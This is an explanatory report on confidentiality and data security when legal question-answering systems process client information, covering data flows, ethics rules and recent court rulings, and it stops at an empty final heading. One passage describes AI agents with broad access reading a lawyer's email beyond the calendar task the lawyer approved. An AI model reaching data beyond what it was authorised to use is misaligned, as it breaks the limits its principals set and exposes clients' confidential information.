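# Confidentiality and Data Security in Legal Question-Answering Systems That Process Client Information

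## What happens to client information inside a legal question-answering system?

A legal question-answering (QA) system is software that answers legal questions in plain language. Some systems draw only on published law, but many also read a firm's own contracts, emails and case files. These documents are full of client information, which means anything a lawyer learns in representing a client, whether or not it is secret. Specialist vendors such as Harvey sell legal QA systems to law firms, the research services Westlaw and Lexis have added them to their databases, and many lawyers use ChatGPT instead.

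Most of these products use a large language model that belongs to another company. A law firm could run a model on its own machines, but *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), a broad assessment of such models, describes the cost as too high for most firms, especially small and medium-sized ones. So client information usually leaves the firm, and several companies may handle it before the system returns an answer.

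Legal question-answering systems usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system finds relevant passages in a document store and gives them to the model with the question. The model can therefore answer questions about a firm's contracts without having been trained on them. Because the model works from the retrieved passages, the search largely determines whose information can appear in the answer.

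### One question, followed through

Suppose a firm represents the buyer in a merger and also represents the buyer's competitor. The firm keeps an ethical wall between the two teams, which prevents each team from seeing the other client's files. An associate on the buyer's team is working on the indemnities, the clauses that require the seller to compensate the buyer if the seller's promises about the company turn out to be false. Sellers want to cap this liability, so the associate asks the system what cap the firm usually agrees to.

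The firm's files include an agreement from last year in which the competitor accepted a cap of 12 per cent of the price when buying a different company. Because the question asks what "usually" happens, a good answer needs many past deals, but the firm's information barrier should keep this one from the person asking. A colleague on the competitor's team would know not to disclose its terms if asked the same question.

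Client information enters the system before anyone asks a question, when somebody uploads the competitor's agreement. Scott (2026), in *Your Data, Your Control*, describes how Harvey handles the file. It travels over an encrypted connection to storage in the customer's region, where Harvey encrypts it. The application decrypts it only in memory, when a query needs it. There are then two full copies of the agreement, the firm's own and the one in Harvey's storage, which the firm's users reach through their accounts. Scott says Harvey's engineers and operations staff have no access to the stored copy unless the customer requires or requests it, for instance in a support case. A firm can also manage the encryption key itself, and if it revokes the key, nobody, including Harvey, can read the stored data. The underlying cloud belongs to a third company, Microsoft, which lists its Azure database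 and hosting services among the parts of Harvey's product.

Next the system splits the agreement into passages and computes each one's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about liability caps get similar numbers even when their wording differs. The system stores the embeddings in a separate database. Hussain (2026), in *How Harvey Secures Embeddings at Scale*, argues that a firm should guard embeddings as it guards the text, because engineers design them to preserve content and attackers have found ways to recover text from them.

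The retrieval database may also hold the text itself. The Illinois Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC), which regulates the state's lawyers, explains in its nonbinding *The Illinois Attorney's Guide to Implementing AI* (2025) that these databases often store confidential text verbatim for extended periods and that a separate company may run them. If the vendor uses an outside model to compute the embeddings, that model's provider also receives every passage. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of embedding requests for up to 30 days, and these logs may include the text.

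When the associate submits the question, the system turns it into an embedding, compares it with the stored ones and picks the closest passages. The competitor's cap clause closely matches the question, so only access rules can keep it out of the results. Harvey's main safeguard at this point is tenant isolation, which separates one customer's data from another's on a shared service. Each customer workspace has its own section of the database. Hussain explains that the database enforces this boundary before the search runs, because filtering the results afterwards could let an attacker infer that a document exists.

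Tenant isolation keeps a rival firm away from the agreement, but it doesn't keep the buyer's team away from the competitor's contract, because both clients' files belong to the same tenant, the law firm. The firm has to recreate its ethical wall inside the workspace, with access rules for each matter. Harvey searches the document collection the user selects or the files the user uploads, so confidentiality depends heavily on who may select which collection.

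As ARDC describes, the system then builds the prompt by placing the retrieved snippets before the user's question, and sends the whole text to the model. The prompt now contains the buyer's question, which reveals that the buyer is negotiating a cap, and clauses from several other clients' deals. If the competitor's clause is among them, the firm is already using one client's information for another client, regardless of what the model writes.

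Who can read a prompt once it reaches the model provider depends on how it is sent. A vendor can use OpenAI's models through OpenAI's API, which connects them to other companies' software. Since March 2023, OpenAI has trained on API data only if the customer opts in. By default, it stores monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires. Files and document indexes that a vendor stores with OpenAI remain there until the vendor deletes them, and a cache may hold an encrypted intermediate form of the prompt for up to 24 hours.

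A vendor can also use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, which changes who can access client information. Microsoft states that prompts, answers and embeddings are not available to OpenAI. But authorised Microsoft employees can read prompts and answers flagged by its abuse monitoring, unless Microsoft has approved the customer for an exemption.

Scott's statement that Harvey's model partners delete the data immediately after each request does not match either set of defaults. It can still be true, but only under special terms such as zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after processing, subject to stated exceptions. OpenAI grants this only on approval, and in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) it acknowledged that some recent deployments of the most advanced models had required customers to accept retention. The associate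 cannot see on the screen which terms apply. ARDC notes that when a product calls an outside model, the vendor, not the lawyer, controls the model's retention setting.

The system answers that most of the firm's deals settle between 10 and 15 per cent, and that the buyer in one recent acquisition took 12. The answer omits the competitor's name, but a team that knows the market might well guess it. The system then saves the question and answer as a conversation in an ordinary cloud database. In ARDC's view, this database often contains the most complete record of a user's dealings with the tool. When a user deletes a conversation, the major model providers generally remove it within about 30 days, but backups can last for weeks or months. Harvey also logs every attempt to access data, and by default its security staff review those logs without seeing the content.

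Meanwhile the associate has pasted the answer into a memo, which goes into the firm's document system, and somebody may upload it again from there. At Harvey, stored embeddings expire with their source document, but the memo does not, so the 12 per cent figure can remain in the buyer's file after the stored agreement it came from is gone.

### Four protections under one word

Lawyers call all of this material "confidential", a word that covers four separate protections. One is the duty of confidentiality, a lawyer's professional duty not to reveal client information without authority and to guard it with reasonable care. In the United States, each state's conduct rules bind the lawyers licensed there to this duty. It always applies, even when there is no lawsuit.

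Attorney-client privilege is much narrower. It is a rule of evidence that protects confidential communications between client and lawyer made to obtain legal advice, and it matters when an opponent, a prosecutor or a court demands to see them. Within limits, US law also protects work product, meaning material prepared for litigation, from disclosure to the other side.

Data-protection law protects the people whom a file identifies, including witnesses and the other side's employees, and it can bind the vendor as well as the firm. The main example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), binding since May 2018. The German state regulator LfDI Baden-Württemberg notes in its *Orientierungshilfen-Navigator KI & Datenschutz (ONKIDA)* (2025) that the GDPR applies whenever an AI application processes personal data. The DSK, the joint body of Germany's data-protection authorities,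 has also issued advisory guidance specifically on retrieval systems, the *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025).

These protections apply differently to the competitor's signed agreement. The duty of confidentiality covers it, even though the seller and the seller's lawyers know every term. Privilege almost certainly does not, because the agreement is a contract with an outside party and nobody wrote it to obtain legal advice. It is not work product either, because the firm drafted it to close a purchase and was not anticipating a lawsuit. If the GDPR applies to the firm, it covers the parts of the agreement that identify living people, such as a founder selling her shares or the employees listed in a schedule.

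The cap clause names no one, so the lawyer's duty is the only one of the four protections that covers it, even though it is the line of the agreement that the competitor would least like the buyer to read. A firm that checked its system only for privilege and personal data would find nothing wrong with the associate's answer.

Other papers from the same deal have different legal protections. Privilege and the duty of confidentiality both cover the firm's email advising the competitor to accept 12 per cent. If the competitor later sues the seller, the firm's notes on how to argue about the cap are work product.

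*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), which describes a search tool for the New Jersey public defender's office, warns that case details submitted to commercial APIs may not be protected by privilege. Courts have begun to rule on this question.

A court can also add a restriction unrelated to the four by issuing a protective order, which limits what parties may do with confidential documents exchanged in a lawsuit. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people who work or have worked in US public defence. Two of them said that prosecutors hand over unredacted bank records, or warrants that identify informants, only on terms that keep the material inside the office and out of AI systems. Those terms prevent defenders from using AI even to transcribe a recording.

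### Who is asking, and through whose tool

The merger example assumes a tool that a law firm runs for its own lawyers, where a person with a professional duty chooses the product and the firm signs a contract for it. ARDC divides the products into two kinds. With ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the company that makes the model also hosts the conversations, and a lawyer can look up its terms directly. With a product that uses another company's model, the vendor has chosen the model, and the lawyer may have to research which safeguards apply.

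A firm or legal-aid body may instead offer the tool to its clients. A tenant facing eviction, for example, might then type her story in her own words before any lawyer has judged how much of it the case needs. The organisation is responsible for the vendors it chose, though she probably does not know who they are. Her phone and password also become weak points that the organisation cannot control. If she is not yet a client, local rules determine whether the lawyers' duty of confidentiality already covers what she typed.

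Someone without a lawyer who tells the same story to a consumer chatbot has much less protection, because no lawyer owes them a duty of confidentiality. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) points out that conversations with a language model lack the legal protection given to conversations with a professional, so they can be subpoenaed and used as evidence. The main protection left may be data-protection law, if the user's country has it.

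The consumer terms of service are also looser. ARDC cites ChatGPT's consumer terms of December 2024, which allow OpenAI to use what people type to improve its models unless they opt out. ARDC classes the free version as a public tool and the paid Plus and Pro versions as "consumer-aligned", so paying for Plus or Pro does not put a lawyer on business terms.

People also move between these settings. A public defender told Cheong and colleagues that clients now arrive with advice from ChatGPT, and that it takes work to talk them out of it. These clients may well have given the chatbot the facts of their cases first, and the defender cannot undo that disclosure.

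### What lawyers say they fear

For *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), Swoopes, Gu and Glassman interviewed 22 legal professionals from several countries, who averaged 16.5 years in the profession. Participants included practising lawyers, company counsel, academics and a few retired people. In Zoom sessions of 60 to 75 minutes, the researchers demonstrated three experimental tools for skimming, comparing and drafting documents, discussed how each might fit the participant's work, and finished with open questions, including one about risks and sensitivities. Two of the researchers then read every transcript and identified themes.

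Participants consistently put confidentiality among the top risks, although it was a side topic in this study and a direct question about risk will prompt people to name one. Six would adopt a tool only if it protected their data, with conditions that included storage in a compliant jurisdiction and a ban on using the data to train models. One worried about liability from cached outputs, and another doubted that systems sold as closed really are. The participant whose concern was closest to the merger example feared that a leak would expose negotiation patterns and internal thinking as well as documents. A table of past indemnity caps contains more or less this kind of information. One self-described fan of AI had no added worries.

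Despite these fears, 20 of the 22 lawyers already used commercial assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot. Some took their own precautions. One removes personal identifiers before pasting text into ChatGPT, and another keeps a library of prompts outside the platform so that the platform does not retain them.

All the public defenders whom Cheong and colleagues interviewed ranked confidentiality as their foremost concern, and 59 per cent had not used AI professionally. Several wanted a tool that keeps everything inside the office. One wanted to give such a tool as much information as possible, because it works better that way, but said that "confidentiality is what limits me from doing that".

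## What must a lawyer do before entering client information?

The limit that the defender describes comes from state conduct rules. Nearly every US state bases its rules on the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, an American Bar Association (ABA) template that is not binding until a state adopts it. Model Rule 1.6(a) forbids a lawyer from revealing information relating to the representation of a client unless the client gives informed consent, representing the client implicitly authorizes the disclosure, or an exception applies, such as preventing a death or obeying a court order.

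Implied permission covers much of ordinary practice. A client who hires a firm to buy a company does not expect a phone call each time the firm emails a draft to the seller's lawyers. Under the official comments to the rule, lawyers in the same firm may also discuss a client's affairs with each other, unless the client has told the firm to confine the information to particular lawyers.

Rule 1.6(c), which the ABA added in 2012, requires a lawyer to make reasonable efforts to prevent inadvertent or unauthorised disclosure of client information and unauthorised access to it. Comment 18 lists factors for judging whether efforts are reasonable: how sensitive the information is, how likely disclosure is without extra safeguards, what those safeguards cost, how hard they are to set up, and how much they would interfere with the lawyer's work, for example by making software too difficult to use.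 A leak does not put the lawyer in breach if the lawyer made reasonable efforts to prevent it. A client can require special security measures or give informed consent to less security than the rule would otherwise require.

Paragraph (c) therefore lets a lawyer weigh cost against risk, but paragraph (a) does not. A lawyer who reveals client information on purpose needs permission, however good the recipient's security is. Much of the disagreement about AI tools is over which paragraph governs an upload. People who think of an upload as revealing the file to a vendor will look for consent, while those who think of it as storing the file with a vendor will look at the vendor's security.

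Rule 5.3 also requires a lawyer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that outside services handle client information in a way compatible with the lawyer's own duties. Examples in the comments include a company that builds a litigation database, a scanning bureau and an internet service that stores client files. How closely the lawyer must supervise a service depends on the provider's experience and reputation, the nature of the service, the contract's confidentiality terms and the law of the place where the provider works.

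### How the ABA committee arrived at consent

On 29 July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The law firm Katten notes that ABA opinions are persuasive but not binding, and that state bars and courts may reach different conclusions. Muchman (2024), a committee member, explains the committee's reasoning to people who run bar admissions.

The committee noted that the duty of confidentiality covers all information relating to a representation, whatever its source. Before entering any of it, a lawyer has to assess the risk both that people outside the firm will see it and that colleagues will see it and fail to protect it, for instance because they do not know it came from a client. These risks depend on the client, the matter, the task and the tool, so the committee did not offer one test for every product.

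The committee singled out what it called self-learning tools, which use what their users enter to improve themselves. Such a tool could reveal one client's information in an answer to a lawyer on another matter, who might then pass it to a different client or file it in court. The committee concluded that a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting client information into a self-learning tool. A lawyer doesn't need consent to use the tool only for ideas, without entering anything about the representation. Zuva, a contract-analysis company, gives the example of asking what counts as a sale of "all or substantially all" assets under Arizona law.

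The committee found this risk even in a tool that only one firm uses, because the risk does not depend on an outsider. If the firm in the merger example had a tool that learned from the competitor's agreement, the associate could receive the 12 per cent figure with no indication of its source. She would then put it in a memo that would go to the buyer. An ethical wall would not prevent this, because it stops people from opening files and nobody would have opened one.

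Soon after the opinion came out, two executives at Zuva, one of them a former corporate lawyer, published a critique of it. They ask why it is a problem for a system to learn from client information when reusing precedents is not. Most large firms leave their document systems open by default and restrict access only for some matters. A lawyer who needs a services agreement searches for old ones, finds a contract drafted for another client and reuses its wording. The executives argue that if this practice is acceptable, the ABA should have limited its restrictions to high-risk cases.

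The committee's point about source partly answers this. A lawyer who opens a precedent can see whose it is and remove the names and numbers before reusing it, and the firm can lock the document later. Neither safeguard is available to someone using a model trained on the same contract. But Zuva's comparison exposes a weakness in the category, because a tool that never learns can cause the same harm. In the merger example, the system retrieved the competitor's clause and included it in a summary without being trained on it.

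Whether such a system counts as self-learning depends on which definition a lawyer uses. Zuva uses the term for tools that use data from earlier users to improve results for later ones, which a shared document store that grows with every upload arguably does. The Florida Bar's advisory Opinion 24-1 of January 2024, as summarised on JD Supra, describes a tool that adds inputs to its existing parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Retrieval does not change these parameters.

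### What makes consent informed

Under Opinion 512, the lawyer must tell the client why the lawyer wants to use the tool, what kinds of client information will be entered, how others might use that information against the client, to what extent later users may gain access to it, and how the tool will benefit the client. Florida's rules define informed consent in the same terms as the ABA's. The definition, as quoted in RumbergerKirk's *The Florida Bar Provides Guidance on Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also calls for an explanation of the "reasonably available alternatives". For a legal QA system, the obvious alternatives are using a tool that does not learn from its inputs and having a lawyer read the documents.

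A stock clause in an engagement letter is not enough, because a client who signs a general authorisation to "use AI tools" on the first day has not been told which documents will go into which product, and often the firm does not know yet either. According to Muchman, the committee called the engagement agreement a logical place to disclose AI use and record the client's instructions. The lawyer has to give the specifics either in that agreement or in a later conversation.

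Zuva's guide to compliance suggests that lawyers who use generative AI in due diligence get the client's explicit consent to the analysis of the documents, and perhaps a second consent before using the results in a report. A firm with hundreds of matters would find that laborious, which is partly why Zuva has doubts about the whole exercise, as discussed below.

### Checking the vendor

Even with the client's consent, a lawyer must check the vendor under Rule 5.3. Under Opinion 512, lawyers should read the terms of use, the privacy policy and related contracts, or consult someone who has. The committee also carried over some checks from older ABA opinions on outsourcing, including the vendor's references and credentials, its system for spotting conflicts among the firm's clients, and whether a court would be available to the firm if the vendor broke the agreement.

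Those older opinions were written for work with a single contractor. A legal QA system usually involves several companies, so the firm has to ask the vendor who they are and what terms the vendor has with each. Zuva adds that a contractual promise is only as good as the vendor's ability to keep it, and advises lawyers to involve people with an IT background.

Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) treats vendor choice as a matter of competence too. A lawyer who picks a tool without evaluating its accuracy or retention policy may fall short of that duty even if no information leaks. Alabama also asks for periodic reassessment, since vendors change their training and retention practices. A firm that buys an expensive closed product still needs to assess the risks. Wisconsin Lawyer's *Closed Source, Open Liability* (2026) warns that even sophisticated systems can expose confidential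 information, and directs firms to consider their own data organisation and internal safeguards as well as the contract.

### How the states have differed since

In a 2025 ethics opinion, the Alaska Bar Association listed Texas, North Carolina, Missouri, Kentucky, Florida and the District of Columbia among the jurisdictions that had reached similar conclusions. They agree on the broad duties, but their wording on consent varies, which matters to a firm with offices in several states.

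Florida's Opinion 24-1 recommends that a lawyer get the client's informed consent before using any third-party generative AI program in a way that discloses confidential information, whether or not the program learns from its inputs. According to JD Supra's summary, the lawyer does not need consent if no confidential information reaches a third party, and running the tool in-house reduces the confidentiality concern.

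Alabama's Formal Opinion 2026-01, from May 2026, is stricter on its face. According to the National Law Review, it creates no new obligations and explains how the existing conduct rules apply. Its confidentiality part opens with the heading "Input Is Disclosure", and it calls for informed consent whenever confidentiality risks "cannot be eliminated". Read literally, that requires consent for almost every outside service, since no vendor can eliminate risk. But the opinion also lets lawyers enter identifiable information if adequate safeguards exist, which is closer to the ABA's reasonable-efforts standard. Its checklist does not resolve this conflict, because one item has the lawyer confirm that the tool is an enterprise system with data protections, and another has the lawyer remove identifying information or obtain consent, apparently even for a tool that passes the first check.

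Alabama is milder on telling clients about AI use. No rule there requires disclosure in all circumstances, but the bar suggests considering it when client-specific information goes into a system, when AI drafts documents for a court or an opponent, or when AI use may affect the fee. Under both Alabama's guidance and Opinion 512, a lawyer must answer honestly if a client asks directly.

The newest state guidance is the New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October 2026. The guidelines are advisory and do not amend New York's conduct rules, as Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) notes. Guideline 6A covers confidentiality and data governance, and Guideline 6B covers confidentiality when using AI tools. Guideline 9D includes vendors and automated systems, along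 with nonlawyer staff, in what a lawyer supervises, much as Rule 5.3 does with outside services.

New York lawyers apply this guidance under the state's binding Rule 1.6, which is narrower than the ABA's rule. It protects information that is privileged, that would probably embarrass or harm the client if disclosed, or that the client has asked the lawyer to keep secret. The competitor's indemnity cap would still qualify, because disclosing it would harm the competitor in its next negotiation.

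### Agents that choose what to read

Consent and vendor checks both assume that a lawyer decides what goes into the tool. An AI agent, which plans and carries out several steps with little supervision, can make that decision itself. The Florida Bar has drafted a second advisory opinion on the subject. The opinion's main example, reported by Robert (2026) in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, is an agent with broad access that a lawyer has told to manage the calendar. To do so, the agent could have other agents review the lawyer's email, record and transcribe meetings, notify people and draft agendas. A lawyer who approved "calendar management" may not have realised that this meant reading the inbox.

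The draft recommends telling clients when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with their lawyer. It would also have lawyers warn clients that chats they start themselves with an outside provider may not be privileged. As of 5 December 2026, the draft is still a proposal. A review committee of the bar's board of governors is due to vote on it the following week, and a final vote would probably come in spring 2027.

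Alabama's more detailed guidance tells lawyers to define in writing what an agent may do alone, require a documented human check before any action, and audit the agent's logs. It also reprints ten "commandments" for legal agents by the lawyer Steven Cordero. One allows an agent to open nonpublic information only when the attorney expressly directs it to, and another allows only the attorney access to what the agent has received. Cordero accepts that writing such rules into an agent does not guarantee that it will follow them. Limiting what the agent can open therefore protects confidentiality better than relying on instructions.

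Other states are still developing their guidance. Oregon's Formal Opinion 2026-208, from February 2026, considers AI agents that interview prospective clients on a firm's website. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) gives the opinion's answer as "Yes, qualified", with conditions that include understanding how the tool works. New York's Guideline 9E covers agentic AI and other systems that have authority to act. In August 2025 the California Supreme Court asked the State Bar of California to consider the subject, and the bar's ethics committee updated its practical guidance in response. The committee also proposed amendments that, according to the Daily Journal (2026), would change only the comments to the rules. Public comment on the amendments closed on 4 May 2026.

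### England and Wales, Europe and Canada

In England and Wales, paragraph 6.3 of the Solicitors Regulation Authority's code of conduct, binding since November 2019, requires solicitors to keep the affairs of current and former clients confidential unless the law requires or permits disclosure or the client consents. In January 2024, the Bar Council, which represents barristers, issued advisory guidance warning its members against sharing privileged or confidential information with generative AI systems.

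Under the English code, a search across a firm's files can put a solicitor's duties in conflict. Paragraph 6.4 requires a solicitor to tell a client all material information that the solicitor knows, with few exceptions. If an associate learns the competitor's cap from an AI answer, that paragraph would require her to tell the buyer, while paragraph 6.3 would require her to keep it confidential. Confidentiality prevails, but she may have to stop acting because she read the answer, even if she tells nobody.

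An advisory guide to generative AI, published by the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE) in October 2025, tells lawyers to keep client information out of such tools unless suitable safeguards exist. The binding secrecy rules are national. In Germany, a section of the Federal Lawyers' Act in force since November 2017 lets lawyers give a service provider the access to client secrets that its service requires without asking the client, if they choose the provider carefully and bind it to secrecy by contract. However, if the service directly serves one client's matter, that client must consent. A firm-wide research system would presumably not need this consent, but a review tool bought for a single deal might. The ABA has nearly the opposite concern, and worries most about tools shared across many matters.

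Canada's provincial law societies set the binding rules, mostly based on a national model code. Rule 3.3-1 of that code requires lawyers to hold client information in strict confidence unless the client has expressly or impliedly authorised disclosure, or another exception applies. In *Can Small-Firm Lawyers Use AI Without Compromising Client Confidentiality?*, Diab (2026) describes Canadian small-firm lawyers who find ChatGPT and Claude useful and relatively cheap but do not know whether they can upload client documents without breaching their duty of confidentiality.

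Small American firms face the same problem, and Alabama applies its guidance equally to solo practitioners while accepting that their resources differ. Cost is a factor under Comment 18, so a sole practitioner need not buy the specialist system that a large firm uses. But cost does not justify using a free account when the same company sells a business version on better terms. Zuva noted in 2024 that OpenAI did not train on content from its team and enterprise plans. Moving to a business plan is therefore probably the most useful single step for a small firm. A lawyer who cannot do that can still ask the tool general legal questions and keep client documents out of it.

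### Does a tool that does not train need consent?

Under most of the guidance, a lawyer should ask the client before using a tool that trains on client information. It is less clear whether the lawyer must also ask before using business products whose contracts forbid such training, which most firms now buy.

Opinion 512 is not entirely clear about when a lawyer needs consent to enter client information. Its confidentiality section ties consent to self-learning tools. Its communication section, in Muchman's summary, requires advance consent for entering client information and does not mention self-learning. This passage probably repeats the confidentiality section's requirement rather than widening it, because it refers back to that section, but a cautious reader could conclude that every upload needs consent.

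The argument that lawyers need not ask for client consent rests on cloud storage. Lawyers have kept client files on other companies' servers for years, and the comments to Rule 5.3 name internet storage as an ordinary outside service. In 2010 the New York State Bar's ethics committee approved online storage if the lawyer takes reasonable care, without requiring client consent. The North Carolina State Bar's *2024 Formal Ethics Opinion 1* (2024) applies this approach to AI, allowing a lawyer to put client documents into a third party's program once satisfied that it is secure enough, as with other outside software. In August 2024 the New York City Bar similarly distinguished closed systems built on a firm's own protected databases from systems that share users' inputs with third parties, the NY Daily Record (2024) reported.

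Supporters of this view also doubt that asking achieves much. When Zuva's chief executive sold his previous company in 2021, the buyer's law firm sent him a form notice that it would use cloud-based AI to review his company's contracts. He agreed at once and found the notice useless. He was the seller, not that firm's client, and he had built the AI product, so he needed less explanation than almost anyone. But he is right to worry that if every matter brings a form about software, clients will sign without reading, even when a request deserves their attention.

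However, a provider that does not train on prompts may still keep them, its staff may read some of them, and it may change its terms. Some of this is true of storage companies too, but a storage company does not normally need to read a contract to keep it, while a model has to process the text in readable form every time. Florida's recommendation makes sense given this difference, because it depends on disclosure to a third party, not on what the third party does with the information afterward. The duty also gives the client control over the information, and some clients care who handles it even when the security risk is small. Zuva reports that the chief information officer of a very large firm said clients occasionally forbid sharing their work product even inside the firm, and that the firm generally refuses such terms.

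For work on a client's own matter, the storage view seems better. A firm that has vetted the tool, made sure client information won't be used for training, and checked how long it is retained is using the kind of outside service that Rule 5.3 covers. The firm should still tell the client, which takes little effort, and respect a refusal. In Florida and Alabama, asking for the client's consent would be safer.

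The comparison with storage no longer holds when the tool uses one client's file to answer questions for another. Unlike a storage service, which returns a document to someone who asked for it, a legal QA system can reveal the document's contents to someone who has never heard of it. The ABA committee required consent because information could pass between matters in this way, and that reason applies equally whether the system trains on the information or retrieves it through search. A firm should therefore ask who could receive a client's information in an answer, as well as whether the model trains on it.

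### The merger example, decided

Assume that the firm practises in a state that follows the ABA's text and Opinion 512, and that its contract bars the vendor from training on client information. The firm holds information from two clients and has to decide separately whether to enter each client's information.

The associate is asking her question to do the buyer's work, so she has the buyer's implied permission to include its information if the firm has vetted the vendor and the companies behind it. The firm should first check that the buyer's instructions to its lawyers do not prohibit AI tools. It should also describe the system in the engagement letter, naming the product and the kinds of documents the firm will enter.

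The firm may also store the competitor's agreement in the system, but only in a collection limited to the competitor's team, not in the one the associate searches. Helping the buyer set a cap does not help carry out the competitor's representation, so the firm lacks implied permission to use the agreement for that purpose. Lawyers in a firm can generally share client information with each other, but here the firm has put up a wall to keep this information with one team. Model Rule 1.8(b) separately forbids using a client's information to that client's disadvantage without informed consent.

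To ask for the competitor's consent, the firm would have to explain how others might use the agreement against the competitor. That would mean disclosing that a rival is negotiating the same clause now, which would expose the buyer's deal. Under the ABA's comments on conflicts of interest, a lawyer cannot properly ask for a client's consent if another client will not allow the disclosure needed for an informed decision. The firm therefore has to keep the agreement out unless the buyer agrees to let the competitor know.

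The firm should exclude any of its other deals that are behind an ethical wall or whose clients have restricted internal use. Lawyers may consult the rest as precedents, but the answer will go to the buyer, who must not be able to work out any one client's terms from it. A range drawn from thirty deals is probably safe, but the associate should delete the sentence about "one recent acquisition" before the answer goes into her memo, because it is unsafe even without a name. If only two or three deals remain, even a range would reveal their terms, and she should instead use the ABA's published survey of private deal terms, which reports indemnity caps without drawing on the firm's client files.

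## What have courts decided about confidential material put into AI tools?

Even if a lawyer follows all of these conduct rules, an opponent may still seek the lawyer's prompts. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, including saved chats with AI tools. This process is called discovery. The side that holds a chat can refuse to hand it over if attorney-client privilege or work-product protection applies. In February 2026, American judges began to rule on whether these protections cover AI chats. Almost all of their decisions concern people who used a public chatbot on their own, so the rulings apply to a law firm's own system only by analogy.

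### United States v. Heppner

In 2025 Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, received a grand jury subpoena and learned that he was the target of a federal investigation. Without any suggestion from his lawyers, he used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write reports on what he might argue in his defence. A grand jury in New York indicted him that October, accusing him of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. FBI agents searched his home in November and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

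Heppner's lawyers claimed privilege over the documents. They argued that he had entered information he learned from them into the AI tool, written the reports in order to talk to them, and later shared the contents with them. Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal district court in Manhattan rejected the claim at a hearing and explained his reasons a week later in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026). Attorney-client privilege requires a communication between a client and a lawyer that is confidential and made for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found at least two of these three elements missing, and perhaps all three.

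The judge considered the fact that Claude is not a lawyer enough to reject the claim of privilege, because a legal discussion between two non-lawyers is not privileged. Some commentators had argued that typing into an AI tool is more like using an online word processor than talking to somebody. The judge replied that using a word processor is not privileged in itself either. In his view, every recognised privilege requires a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can be disciplined.

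He also found that the exchanges were not confidential. Under the privacy policy Claude's users accepted, Anthropic collected prompts and answers, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including regulators. It could disclose them in connection with a lawsuit even without a subpoena. Notes that a client writes privately for a lawyer can be privileged, but Heppner had shared the equivalent of his notes with Anthropic first.

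The judge called the remaining element, legal advice, a closer call. Since no lawyer had sent Heppner to Claude, the question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. When prosecutors asked it, Claude answered that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. This is the weakest part of the opinion, because the disclaimer shows what Anthropic is willing to promise, while Heppner had plainly gone to Claude for help with his defence.

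Heppner's documents did not become privileged when he later gave them to his lawyers. Lawyers have more reason to worry about a footnote than about this main holding. In the footnote, Rakoff wrote that if Heppner typed in privileged advice from his lawyers, he waived the privilege, or gave it up, by sharing that advice with Claude and Anthropic, just as he would have by telling any other outsider.

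The work-product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own. Rakoff said that, under the decisions of the federal appeals court for New York, the doctrine protects lawyers' thinking and so covers material prepared by a lawyer or at a lawyer's direction. Heppner's lawyers conceded that the reports did not reflect their strategy when he wrote them, although the reports did affect it. The defence cited *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 ruling from the same district that protected a litigant's own communications without requiring a lawyer to have directed them. Rakoff disagreed with *Shih*, which did not bind him, and his own ruling does not bind other judges.

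The judge left open what would happen if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, saying that Claude "might arguably" then have worked like a trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent. He cited *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 appeals decision that extended privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs. This tentative wording leaves room for later argument, but it is not a rule that firms can rely on.

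### Two judges protect self-represented litigants

On the day of the *Heppner* hearing, federal magistrate judge Anthony Patti in Michigan ruled for Sohyon Warner, who had used ChatGPT and was suing her employer without a lawyer. The defendants had demanded every document about her use of AI tools in the case. According to Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026), Patti held that Warner had prepared the material in anticipation of litigation, that it was not relevant, and that even if it were marginally relevant, the demand was out of proportion to the needs of the case.

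The defendants also argued that Warner had waived any protection by giving her material to ChatGPT. Judge Patti answered that a party waives work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way likely to let an adversary obtain it. He wrote that AI programs are "tools, not persons", even if administrators are somewhere in the background. He added that, under the defendants' theory, drafting a document in nearly any modern way would forfeit protection.

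The Colorado case *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* began as a dispute over which AI tool Morgan was using. Morgan, who was suing a former employer without a lawyer, had apparently put the company's confidential documents into the tool and would not name it. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell held that work-product protection can cover a self-represented litigant's AI material. She relied on the text of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3), which protects documents prepared for litigation "by or for another party or its representative". Some courts had protected only lawyers' papers before a 1970 amendment extended the rule to the party's own.

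She accepted that companies behind public chatbots collect user data, but did not think this ended all expectation of privacy. She pointed out that Google hosts millions of people's email and asked whether anyone with a Gmail account has therefore lost all claim to confidentiality. She added that chatbots invite people to confide in them, which makes an expectation of privacy more reasonable. An opponent was also very unlikely to see Morgan's chats unless a court ordered Morgan to produce them.

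Morgan still had to name the tool. He had not shown how naming it would reveal his strategy, and the company needed the name to find out where its documents had gone.

### Why the results differ

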